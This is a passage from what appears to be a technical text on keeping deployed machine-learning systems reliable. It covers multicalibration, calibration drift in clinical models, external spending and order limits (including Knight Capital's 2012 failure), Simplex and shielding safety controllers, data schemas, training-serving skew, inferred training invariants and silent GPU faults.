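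They also give a procedure for achieving multicalibration. It searches for a group and a level of prediction at which outcomes differ from predictions, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more violations. They prove that any model can be made multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error, and large shifts improve accuracy. This makes multicalibration attractive as a requirement that has to hold after every update. Unlike the certified weight regions in the previous section, it doesn't prevent a model from becoming more accurate.

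The cost is in data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many cases a learner needs to bring the calibration error down to ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Requirement | Cases needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | ε⁻² | 4 times as many |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of groups | ε⁻² | 4 times as many |
| Multicalibration, number of groups grows as ε shrinks | ε⁻³ | 8 times as many |

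At an error of one percentage point, ε⁻² is 10,000 and ε⁻³ is a million. Calibration is easy to achieve partly because the learner can estimate one average and predict it every time. The fixed-group result is also less favorable than it looks, because its simple method splits the cases into every combination of group memberships, and the number of combinations can double with each added group.

These figures are for learning a predictor, not for checking one. The error measure weights each group by its size, so a group with 1% of the traffic can contribute at most 0.01 to the error, and a guarantee of ε = 0.01 does not limit the error within that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition protects small groups, down to a minimum share γ of the population. In their original bound, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but in proportion to γ^(−3/2),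 so lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% multiplies the data needed by about 32.

Drift in only part of the data is also slow to detect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a continuous calibration check that detected 96.2% of simulated drifts that began in part of the data and expanded, but took an average of 1,919 observations to detect them.

### Multicalibration in production

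Tax and colleagues run the largest deployment of multicalibration they know of, covering hundreds of models at Meta. They found that engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so their method requires only a list of input features. It trains a set of decision trees to correct the existing model, using those features and the model's prediction as inputs. It then repeats this on the corrected predictions until the error on held-out data stops falling.

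In live comparisons, the corrected version beat the existing one on 24 of 27 models, all of which already had a simpler calibration step. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, overall calibration error fell for 86%, and the median change was a 54% reduction. These production results cover overall calibration and accuracy. The evidence on groups comes from 11 public datasets, where the method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average.

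Some models got worse. In a second evaluation, of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse in the first evaluation and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. They also warn that the method can make predictions worse after concept drift. Engineers make a model multicalibrated on the data they use to correct it, and they still have to check whether it stays multicalibrated on later data.

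McMahan and colleagues had a similar goal in 2013, four years before Hébert-Johnson and colleagues named the idea. They defined success as good calibration across a wide range of possible ways to divide the data, but they could offer no theoretical guarantee that their corrections would work, because the model's predictions influence which ads users see and so which outcomes it learns from.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

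Hospitals use similar models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. They compared the week three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
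| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds, but this explains only part of the rise in the share. Even if none of the patients missing from the later week would have had an alert, the share would have risen only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

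Wong and colleagues found a shift in the model's output but didn't measure its accuracy, so their figures can't establish prediction bias. They would also have needed to know how many patients developed sepsis. If that number had risen in step with the predictions, there might have been no bias. Such outcomes can come late, and treatment prompted by an alert can change them. The nurses had good reason to complain whether or not the predictions were accurate, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis and even correct alerts might have been a nuisance.

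### Calibration drift in clinical models

Medical researchers use the term "calibration drift" for a model's gradual loss of calibration after release. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that this can occur while overall accuracy stays stable. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration drift consistently appeared as an early failure in clinical systems, and recommends checking calibration regularly instead of relying only on ranking measures or counts of alerts.

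Two other clinical studies suggest that a model's overall level of predicted risk often becomes wrong while the rest of the model stays accurate. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested a model on more recent patients. The model still ranked patients about as well as in other settings, and the spread of its predictions was almost exactly right, with a calibration slope of 0.994 (ideally 1). But the measure of the overall level was 0.283, when it should have been zero. On the usual log-odds scale, this means that patients given a 20% risk actually had a risk of about 25%.

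*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which used 2010 to 2020 records from Polish intensive care units, found the same pattern with the opposite sign, as the model predicted too many deaths in the last fifth of the data. The paper calls this level drift, which engineers can repair by re-estimating the baseline risk. In structural drift, the weights on individual inputs become wrong and the model needs refitting. Many risk factors had also changed their association with death, but the changes partly canceled out within the model. Prediction bias would reveal the level drift in both studies, but an engineer would need to check the calibration slope, or slices of the data, to rule out structural drift.

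Recalibration isn't always a stable repair. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared update policies over nine yearly periods and found that recalibrating on a schedule lowered the average calibration error but made the error vary more from year to year. Corrections can also do harm, as some of Liu's corrections to click models did.

*A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes checking the ratio of observed to expected events at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and recalibrating if it moves 20% from its reference value. The paper did not test the model for drift over time, so the rule is a suggestion. The click example, with 240 clicks observed and 300 expected, has a ratio of 0.8 and would just trigger recalibration. So would 24 clicks when 30 were expected, although that shortfall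 could easily be chance. With 30,000 expected clicks, a 5% shortfall would be almost nine times the sampling error but would not trigger recalibration. That is reasonable only if a 5% error does little harm.

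## Can limits on actions hold whatever the system learns?

Comparing predictions with clicks can reveal an error only after the ads have run and the advertisers have paid. In the meantime, code outside the model can enforce an action limit on spending, volume or rate, such as a cap on a bidding system's hourly spending.

Such a limit can be an invariant in the strict sense that programmers use for loops. Let S be the amount spent so far this hour, O the most that outstanding bids could still cost, and L the limit. Before a new bid b leaves the system, the code checks whether

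S + O + b ≤ L

and rejects the bid if the sum is too large. The total starts the hour within L, and every accepted bid keeps it there, so spending can't exceed L whatever number the model produced for b. As with the bank's ledger, the property concerns only the system's own records, so retraining can't break it. But every bid has to pass through the check, the records have to be complete, and no update may touch L.

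### From the limit to a response

Suppose a bidding system normally spends $10,000 an hour, and its engineers set the limit at three times that. A bad update then raises spending to $50,000 an hour. The system reaches $30,000 after 36 minutes, and the code rejects every bid for the rest of the hour. If nobody intervenes, the count resets on the hour and the system spends another $30,000. Over a day that comes to $720,000 instead of the usual $240,000.

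Rejecting bids is therefore only the first step. The Google engineers who recommended action limits also wanted an automated alert whenever a system reaches one. An engineer then has to find out whether demand rose or the model broke, and can start by checking the latest update, the prediction bias and the incoming data. In the meantime, the system can stay stopped, or an older model can bid under a lower limit.

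Stockbrokers use two kinds of limit. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes "hard" blocks, which reject an order, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. In the bidding example, a soft limit of $20,000 would alert someone after 24 minutes, 12 minutes before the hard limit.

Setting the limit over a shorter period would stop the jump sooner. A limit of $500 a minute allows the same hourly total, and the faulty system would reach it in 36 seconds. But spending varies more from minute to minute than from hour to hour, so this limit would also stop a healthy system more often. The harm from stopping depends on the system. A bidder that stops loses some sales. A spam filter that reaches its limit must either deliver the remaining suspicious messages or hold them all, and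 a real wave of spam, when users need the filter most, would push it to that limit.

### Who may move the limit?

The $30,000 limit has no effect on a slow drift. If spending creeps up to $25,000 an hour without any good reason, the system wastes $360,000 a day and never triggers an alert. Legitimate growth does reach the limit. At 5% a week, spending triples after

ln 3 / ln 1.05 ≈ 22.5 weeks,

so the system starts to reject good bids in week 23. If the busiest hour of the week runs at twice the average, that hour reaches the limit in week 9.

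A limit that adjusts automatically, say to three times the previous week's average, leaves room for faults as well as for business growth. A fault that multiplied spending by 2.9 every week would take it from $10,000 to $84,100 an hour in two weeks without reaching the limit. The system's learned behavior would be setting the limit, so what the system learned could loosen it. Engineers should base any increase on other evidence, such as the budgets that advertisers have signed or the sales that followed the clicks. If spending has risen only because the model now predicts more clicks, they should check the prediction bias before raising the limit.

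Staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), leaves the size of a broker's financial limits to the broker's reasonable business judgment. But the broker should be prepared to show why it chose each amount, how that amount meaningfully limits losses, and how it checks that the limit is still appropriate. Customers can't adjust the financial limits on their own orders. The broker may raise a limit after orders have reached it, but it must document the reason and keep the excess orders blocked while it decides. For an adaptive system, this suggests that neither the model nor a team whose bonus depends on the model's spending should control the limit.

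FINRA lists brokers that had no adequate procedure for approving changes to limits during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases expired, though it doesn't report how many. The bank Merrill Lynch set limits too high to work. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' worth of trading, in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The bank disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Some of its other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and it cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began. Limits should be broad enough to avoid spurious alarms, as the Google engineers advise, but also low enough that the firm could bear the loss if the system reached them.

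### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, whose loss the Google engineers cited, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software was conventional and did not learn. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

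On August 1, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had a working counter. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million.

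Knight had several controls that might have helped:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| 97 automated e-mails about the error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders received before the opening, including the 212 |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that were still outstanding |
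| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing connected it to the sending of orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged in heavy trading |

The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders, the kind that Merrill Lynch set too high, would have let nearly everything through. Knight needed a limit on the running total of its positions. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, and at a steady rate of growth they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

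The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison doesn't require anyone to judge how large a number is reasonable or to raise a limit as the business grows, because a broker should never buy more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. The nearest equivalent for a bidding system is a check that spending on a campaign doesn't exceed the budget its advertiser approved.

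Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Engineers often use an earlier version of a learning system as a fallback, but this is safe only if they have recently tested that version on the inputs it would now receive.

### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule on such limits, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to:

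- reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole
- reject orders that appear to be errors because of their price or size, singly or over a short period, or because they are duplicates
- keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control
- review the controls at least once a year, with a yearly certification by the chief executive.

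The SEC's staff add that the checks must run automatically before an order reaches the exchange, so a broker can't send the order first and then try to cancel it. Knight's reviews mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

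Most of this carries over to learning systems because a limit outside the model works the same way whatever caused the bad orders. The rule covers orders from both human traders and programs. Knight's failure also began with an update, and a system that retrains every few hours is updated much more often. Comparing orders received with orders sent carries over less well, because Knight's router should have sent orders for exactly the number of shares requested, while nobody knows exactly how much a bidding system should spend within its budget.

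### When stopping is not enough

A bidding system that stops bidding is in a fairly safe state. But a car traveling toward a wall at 20 meters per second is in danger even if software has stopped the learned controller from accelerating. If the brakes slow the car by 5 meters per second every second, it needs

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters

to stop, so something else has to take control at least 40 meters from the wall.

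Control engineers have a standard design for this, the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. One of the design's original purposes was to let engineers safely update control software while the system was running. Under the exact switching rule in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the safe controller takes over if the learned controller's next action would lead to a state from which the safe controller could no longer guarantee safety. The safe controller doesn't have to be good at the task, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*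 (2026) points out, and in the car it only has to brake.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, apply this to a controller that keeps learning while it operates a real four-legged robot. They describe the robot's state by a list of numbers s and define the safe region as all states with

sᵀPs ≤ 1,

where P is a fixed matrix, so the region is a multidimensional ellipse. When the left-hand side reaches a threshold ε below 1, a verified controller takes over for a set time and steers the robot back toward the center. Its actions also replace the learner's unsafe ones in the data for further training. The guarantee is meant to hold at every stage of learning, whether or not the learner ever becomes safe by itself.

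The guarantee still depends on a physical model of the machine and its surroundings. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, the car needs 80 meters to stop. If the monitor still switches to the safe controller 40 meters from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 14 meters per second, even though the monitor and the safe controller both worked as verified. Assuming a wet road all year would prevent this but make the car brake too early on dry days. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues recalculate the safe region for current conditions while the system runs, because a region that is smaller than necessary restricts the learned controller for no benefit (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026).

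*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding to reinforcement learning. A shield restricts individual actions instead of handing over control. Engineers write a safety requirement, such as "the water in the tank never falls below 1 liter", and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment. It finds the set W of all states from which the system can stay safe forever, even if the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow it is also in W. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it.

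Membership of W is a loop invariant. If the system starts in W, every permitted action keeps it there, whichever learning algorithm chose the action and however badly the training has gone. Engineers therefore don't have to predict what the system will learn, but they do have to bound how the environment can change, because the invariant holds only if their model includes everything the real environment can do. If they assumed that at most 2 liters a minute can leave the tank, and a pipe bursts, the shield may permit an action that lets the tank run dry.

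### A safety filter that is itself learned

Calculating a safe region becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions, as when a car relies on camera images. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, train a model to estimate how safe each action is, and train a backup controller to choose the actions with the highest estimates. The usual filter switches to the backup when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. Theirs adjusts the threshold according to how much recent estimates overstated safety, using adaptive conformal inference, a method for adjusting error margins as data arrive.

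They tested the filters on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, using only images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under backup control | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 20% target error rate | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
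| Adaptive, 10% target error rate | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Compared with the fixed threshold, the stricter adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps by 86% and goals reached by 31%. The car reached far fewer goals with either kind of filter than without one, and the unfiltered car reached about five times as many as the car with the fixed threshold. In a simpler simulation with random disturbances to speed and steering, the adaptive filter made less difference, reducing unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 per run.

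In these results, a step counted as unsafe when the learned safety estimate fell below the required level, not when a collision occurred, so the test relied on the same estimate as the filter. The guarantee is also much weaker than that of a verified controller. At a 10% target, up to one step in ten may turn out less safe than the filter's calculated bound in the long run, and nobody has verified that the backup controller can recover. Huriot and colleagues accept this and call the guarantee "soft".

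Their filter adjusts its own limit based on the error in its estimates. They assume that this error grows when real danger grows. This is plausible for a disturbance such as unreliable steering, which makes the next state worse than the estimate implied. But if the learned estimates miss an unfamiliar kind of obstacle altogether, they stay high until the collision, and the limit doesn't move.

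## What can be required of the data and the training run?

An action limit takes effect only after a model's outputs have become extreme. The fault often lies earlier, in the data the model receives or the program that trains it, and engineers can set requirements for both. Breck and colleagues treat checks on input data as the first line of defense because a model's inputs should be easier to understand than its internal behavior, which is hard to check for correctness.

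The person who wrote the program that fills in a user's country can say what its output should look like, whereas nobody can say in advance what probability a click model should give a particular yarn ad. A rule about the country can also be checked without outcomes or a large sample, since a country code of "7" is wrong the first time it appears. The rule doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still applies after retraining.

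### Schemas

A schema is a written description of the data that a program can check automatically. Part of one for a click model might look like this:

| Input | Type | Permitted values | Share that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's country | Text | One of 40 listed codes | 0.1% |
| Device | Text | Desktop, phone or tablet | None |
| Hour of the day | Whole number | 0 to 23 | None |
| Ad's past click rate | Number | 0 to 1 | 5% |

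The rules on types and values apply to each record, but the limits on missing values apply to a whole batch and again raise the problem of choosing a threshold. New ads have no past click rate, so a busy week for new advertisers could raise the missing share from 4% to 6%, which would trigger an alert even though the change is harmless.

Engineers can build a schema by computing statistics on the training data and then adjusting them. Breck and colleagues suggest that it may also help to write down expectations first, so that the data doesn't anchor them. If the logs already lack a country for 30% of phone users, a schema copied from the logs will permit that many missing values.

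A schema can't detect values that are plausible but wrong. Suppose a model's country input used to come from the user's account, and after an upgrade it comes from the network connection. Every country code is still on the schema's list, but the input now means something else for anyone traveling. Breck and colleagues therefore also want the team that runs the model to hear about any change in the systems that supply its data.

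### A new country code

Suppose the schema's list of country codes includes GB, the standard code for the United Kingdom, and on Tuesday the check finds a code that isn't on the list. An engineer has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. The table gives invented numbers of ad displays for two versions of that Tuesday.

| Code | Monday | Tuesday, if the data are wrong | Tuesday, if the schema is wrong |
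|---|---|---|---|
| GB | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| UK | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| HR | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

If the new code is UK and GB has lost the same number of displays, a program has probably started writing the country differently. The engineer leaves the schema alone, asks the responsible team for a repair, and changes UK back to GB before the model trains on those records. In the meantime, predictions get worse for British users labeled UK. If the model is a logistic regression with a weight of 0.3 on GB, these users lose that weight, and a prediction of 15.3% falls to 11.8%.

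If the new code is HR, for Croatia, and the company has just started selling ads there, the schema is out of date. Adding HR to the schema stops the alert, but the model has not been trained on data from Croatian users, so the engineer should watch the prediction bias for Croatia until it has.

A system that accepted every new code automatically would have added UK as well. An online model would then learn a weight for UK, and the prediction bias would fade, but British displays would remain split between two codes, with less data for each. The list of codes therefore stays fixed only until someone decides to change it. Engineers can always require, however, that no record with an unlisted value reaches training until someone has decided how to handle it.

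*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for such checks and argues that engineers should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm. One part of the system computes statistics on each batch. Another compares them with the schema and suggests changes to the schema where the two disagree. A third generates artificial data that fit the schema and runs the training code on them, which can expose assumptions in the code that the schema leaves out. For example, code that takes the logarithm of a count will fail if the schema permits a count of zero. Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day. This shows that schemas are practical on a large scale, but the figures don't show how many alerts pointed to real faults.

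### Equal values in training and in serving

Two programs often compute a model's inputs. One computes them live when a user makes a request, so it has to be fast. The other computes them from stored logs for training, and engineers write it to be flexible. Training-serving skew occurs when the two programs produce different values for the same case.

Suppose one input is the number of ads a user has clicked that day. At 10:00, a user who has not clicked any ads that day sees the yarn ad and clicks on it. The live program computes 0 for this display. The training program runs at night and counts clicks from the whole day, so it computes 1. That count includes the click the model should predict. In the training data, a user with a count of 0 never clicks. A model trained on this data would predict clicks on logged displays very well, but in live use it would give almost no chance of a click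 to anyone who hadn't clicked yet that day. The schema permits both 0 and 1, so it would not catch the error.

Breck and colleagues recommend saving a sample of the live values, with an identifier for each display, and comparing them with the values used in training. The two should be identical, so nobody has to choose a tolerance, and changes in users' behavior cannot cause a false alarm. A weaker method compares summary statistics of the two sets, such as the average and the share of missing values. It needs thresholds and can miss errors that cancel out.

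Breck and colleagues found that this kind of skew had caused production problems for many of the teams they interviewed, yet the check for it was one of the least common. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of the check, and suggest building it into shared software so that each team doesn't have to write its own. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file of completely untested code computed its model's inputs.

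### When the fault is upstream

The Google engineers who proposed monitoring upstream producers wanted each one to meet a service level objective, a measurable target for a service's performance over a stated period. For example, a producer of click data might have to deliver at least 99% of its hourly files complete and within 30 minutes, measured over 30 days. There are 720 files in that period, so at most seven may be late or incomplete.

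A data producer's objective has to suit the learning system. A producer whose other customers only read daily reports might promise complete data by the next morning, which is too late for a model that trains every hour. A producer can also meet an overall objective despite a local failure. For example, one that delivers 99.9% of its records may have lost every record from a country with 0.1% of the traffic.

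Suppose that users click on 3% of ads on every device, and that at 14:00 the service that records clicks starts losing half of the clicks made on phones. The data producer's own check detects the loss within five minutes. The outcome depends on whether the alert also reaches the learning system, which in this example adapts fully to new data within an hour.

| Time | Alert passed on | Alert not passed on |
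|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Training stops, and the current model keeps serving | Only the producer's engineers know, and training continues |
| 15:00 | The model still predicts 3% on phones | The model predicts 1.5% on phones |
| 16:00 | The producer restores the lost clicks, and training resumes | The producer repairs the service, and phone users seem to click twice as often as predicted |

A lost click looks like an ordinary display that nobody clicked, so the data pass the schema check. If the alert is passed on, the first system loses two hours of fresh training. In the second system, the prediction bias may trigger an alarm soon after 14:00, but the numbers would look the same if a new page layout had hidden the ads on phones. By 15:00 the model has adapted to the faulty outcomes and the bias is back to zero. If a click is worth $2, an advertiser bidding by the prediction now offers 3 cents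 for a display worth 6. At 16:00 the return of correct data sets off the bias alarm again, and an engineer who looks upstream will find nothing wrong. The faulty outcomes also stay in the log and can distort the next model trained on it.

Several teams told Breck and colleagues that their inputs came from a much larger upstream service, whose engineers would discover any problem. That is some protection, but the smaller team may need things from the data that the larger one never checks. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, advises engineers at such companies to make sure that data owners know where and when the model needs the data, and to agree on whom to contact when something fails. The learning system should also send alerts to whatever uses its predictions, which in this example is the auction.

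The response to a failed check needs as much care as the check. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made thousands of sites unreachable. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions, which introduced duplicate data into a file of inputs for a machine learning model. According to Converge Digest, the file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 inputs, and the programs that route traffic crashed. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare had fixed the main problem by 14:30 by restoring an earlier file. The limit was a kind of data invariant, and the file violated it. If Cloudflare had enforced the limit before sending the file out, its servers could have continued with the previous one.

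### How often is machine learning to blame?

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience with continuous training pipelines to examine 96 outages of one of Google's largest and oldest. Sixty of the outages (about 62%) had causes outside machine learning. They found that the outages had more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, in which many machines share the work, than with machine learning.

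McGlohon, also at Google, summarizes the same study differently, with 30% of the causes "inherent to ML" and 40% inherent to distributed systems. The first count leaves 36 outages, or 37.5%, for machine learning, so the exact share depends on how the causes are classified, but it is a minority in both counts. McGlohon gives badly checked releases, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems as examples of the usual causes. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* likewise describes most failures in large machine learning systems as "basic, not subtle."

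These figures are a good reason to spend effort on ordinary checks of files, deadlines and releases. They are weaker evidence about how often learning itself goes wrong, because they come from one pipeline at one company and count only outages, which are failures that somebody noticed. A pipeline that loses half its phone clicks for two hours and keeps running may never be counted.

### Numerical stability and age

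Some requirements on training are as simple as a schema. Breck and colleagues recommend an alert the first time a training run produces an infinite value or a NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one can spread through the weights within a few updates. They also suggest setting plausible bounds on the weights and on the share of a network's units that output zero, because a unit that outputs zero for every input contributes nothing to the network's output. Engineers may have to revise these bounds when they change the model, but the NaN rule stays the same.

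The model's age is just as easy to check. When a training pipeline stalls, the last model keeps serving without crashing, and its predictions slowly get worse. Engineers can find out how old a model can safely get by giving older models to a small share of users and measuring how much performance drops. Breck and colleagues also recommend tracking the age of the data at each stage of the pipeline, to locate a stall quickly. A model trained an hour ago may still rely on a list of the most popular apps that hasn't been updated for a month.

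### Invariants inferred from healthy runs

Other training errors leave no NaN and no stale file. In 2022 HuggingFace spent three and a half months training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 processors (GPUs). The GPUs split most of the model's layers between them, but each kept a full copy of certain small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug capped the size of updates to these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. Nobody noticed for ten days because the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, looked normal. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the bug in a small model. After 4,000 training steps, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 4.7%.

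Jiang and colleagues first expected that rules for training would have to be probabilistic, since training involves so much randomness. They concluded that the randomness depends on what one measures. The loss is noisy, but the copies of a layer should match exactly at every step, however much the weights change. This requirement is close to the loop invariant in Euclid's algorithm.

Writing such rules by hand for every training program would be impractical, so they built a tool, TrainCheck, that infers them from runs believed to be healthy. It records which functions the program calls, in what order and with what results, along with short fingerprints of the weights. It then looks for relations that fit five templates:

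| Template | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Two values stay equal | Copies of a layer on different GPUs match |
| One event contains another | A call that updates the model changes its weights |
| Calls follow an order | The program clears old gradients before computing new ones |
| Arguments agree or differ | Parallel data loaders use different random seeds |
| Outputs meet a condition | A processed batch has as many items as the original |

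(Gradients are the slopes of the loss that determine each update.)

Most of these rules hold only in some circumstances. In the BLOOM setup, comparing two sets of weights produced 38 mismatches for every match, because most layers differ between GPUs. A method that kept only the most frequent patterns would discard the rule. TrainCheck instead looks for a condition that is true of every match and false of every mismatch, and drops the rule if it finds none. Here it found that the weights match when the layer is not split across GPUs and the copies are on different GPUs. A short run on two GPUs was enough to infer this rule.

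Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss and accuracy caught two between them, and an existing tool that checks the dimensions of the data caught one. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in widely used training software. It usually slowed training by less than 2%, though tiny programs took up to 1.6 times as long.

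The rules depend heavily on the example runs. With five or six example programs of a similar kind, the false positive rate stayed below 2%. But when Jiang and colleagues applied rules from a single example to a very different program, they got 100 reported violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. More than half of those 48 were reports that the program never used a function that its type of model doesn't need. This is another case of the anchoring problem, because a rule inferred from examples may describe only how those examples happened to work. Engineers who change the training program will have to review its inferred rules, just as they review a schema when the company enters a new country.

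TrainCheck missed a run that stopped too early because of a miscalculated number of steps, and a fault in saving the model. It also can't inspect code that a compiler has optimized for speed. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026)

 examines errors in this layer, which the paper describes as critical but understudied. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, take an approach closer to a loop proof for one class of bugs, those that arise when engineers divide training between many GPUs. They start from a logical specification of the model and verify that the divided version is equivalent to it. All these methods check that the program trains as intended, and none of them checks the data. A run that learned from a log with half its phone clicks missing could satisfy every rule.

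### Faulty hardware

A GPU can compute a wrong answer without reporting an error, even when the code is correct. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours during training on 16,000 GPUs. Silent corruption by a GPU accounted for about 1.4% of these failures, or roughly one case every eight days.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model, and the loss jumped at different points in at least six of them. A bug in the code would normally cause the jump at the same point each time. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because a fault may appear only with particular data.

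Their method requires identical inputs to produce identical outputs, down to the last bit, regardless of what the model learns. After a suspicious event, the system gives two copies of the model the same batch and compares fingerprints of their results. Engineers first have to remove every source of randomness from training, which had no measurable effect on its speed. The comparison adds about 3% to the running time. ByteDance has used the method to deal with 40 incidents.

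Testing the GPUs once before they go into service would not be enough, because only a quarter of the faults in the study had appeared by then, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The comparison starts only after something looks wrong, so it can't find corruption that leaves the loss looking normal. Even a direct search for faults could take a long time, since the rarest one produced a wrong result in about one of every 100 million repetitions.

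## How can a system be checked continually without constant false alarms?

Engineers can check exactly whether two copies of a layer match, but they can only estimate a deployed model's error rate from a sample of outcomes. An alarm based on that estimate will sometimes be false, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each daily check.

### The problem of repeated looking

Suppose engineers test the click model's error every night, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that day's data and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 days is

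1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

On average there will be three false alarms. If the engineers test all the data collected so far instead, successive results will be similar, so the chance of a false alarm will rise more slowly. But *When Your Model Stops Working* points out that a test designed for a single sample will eventually give a false alarm if engineers repeat it forever, even on a stable model.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems where one language model grades another's output. The default method, a standard test on a rolling window of recent scores, raised alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another.

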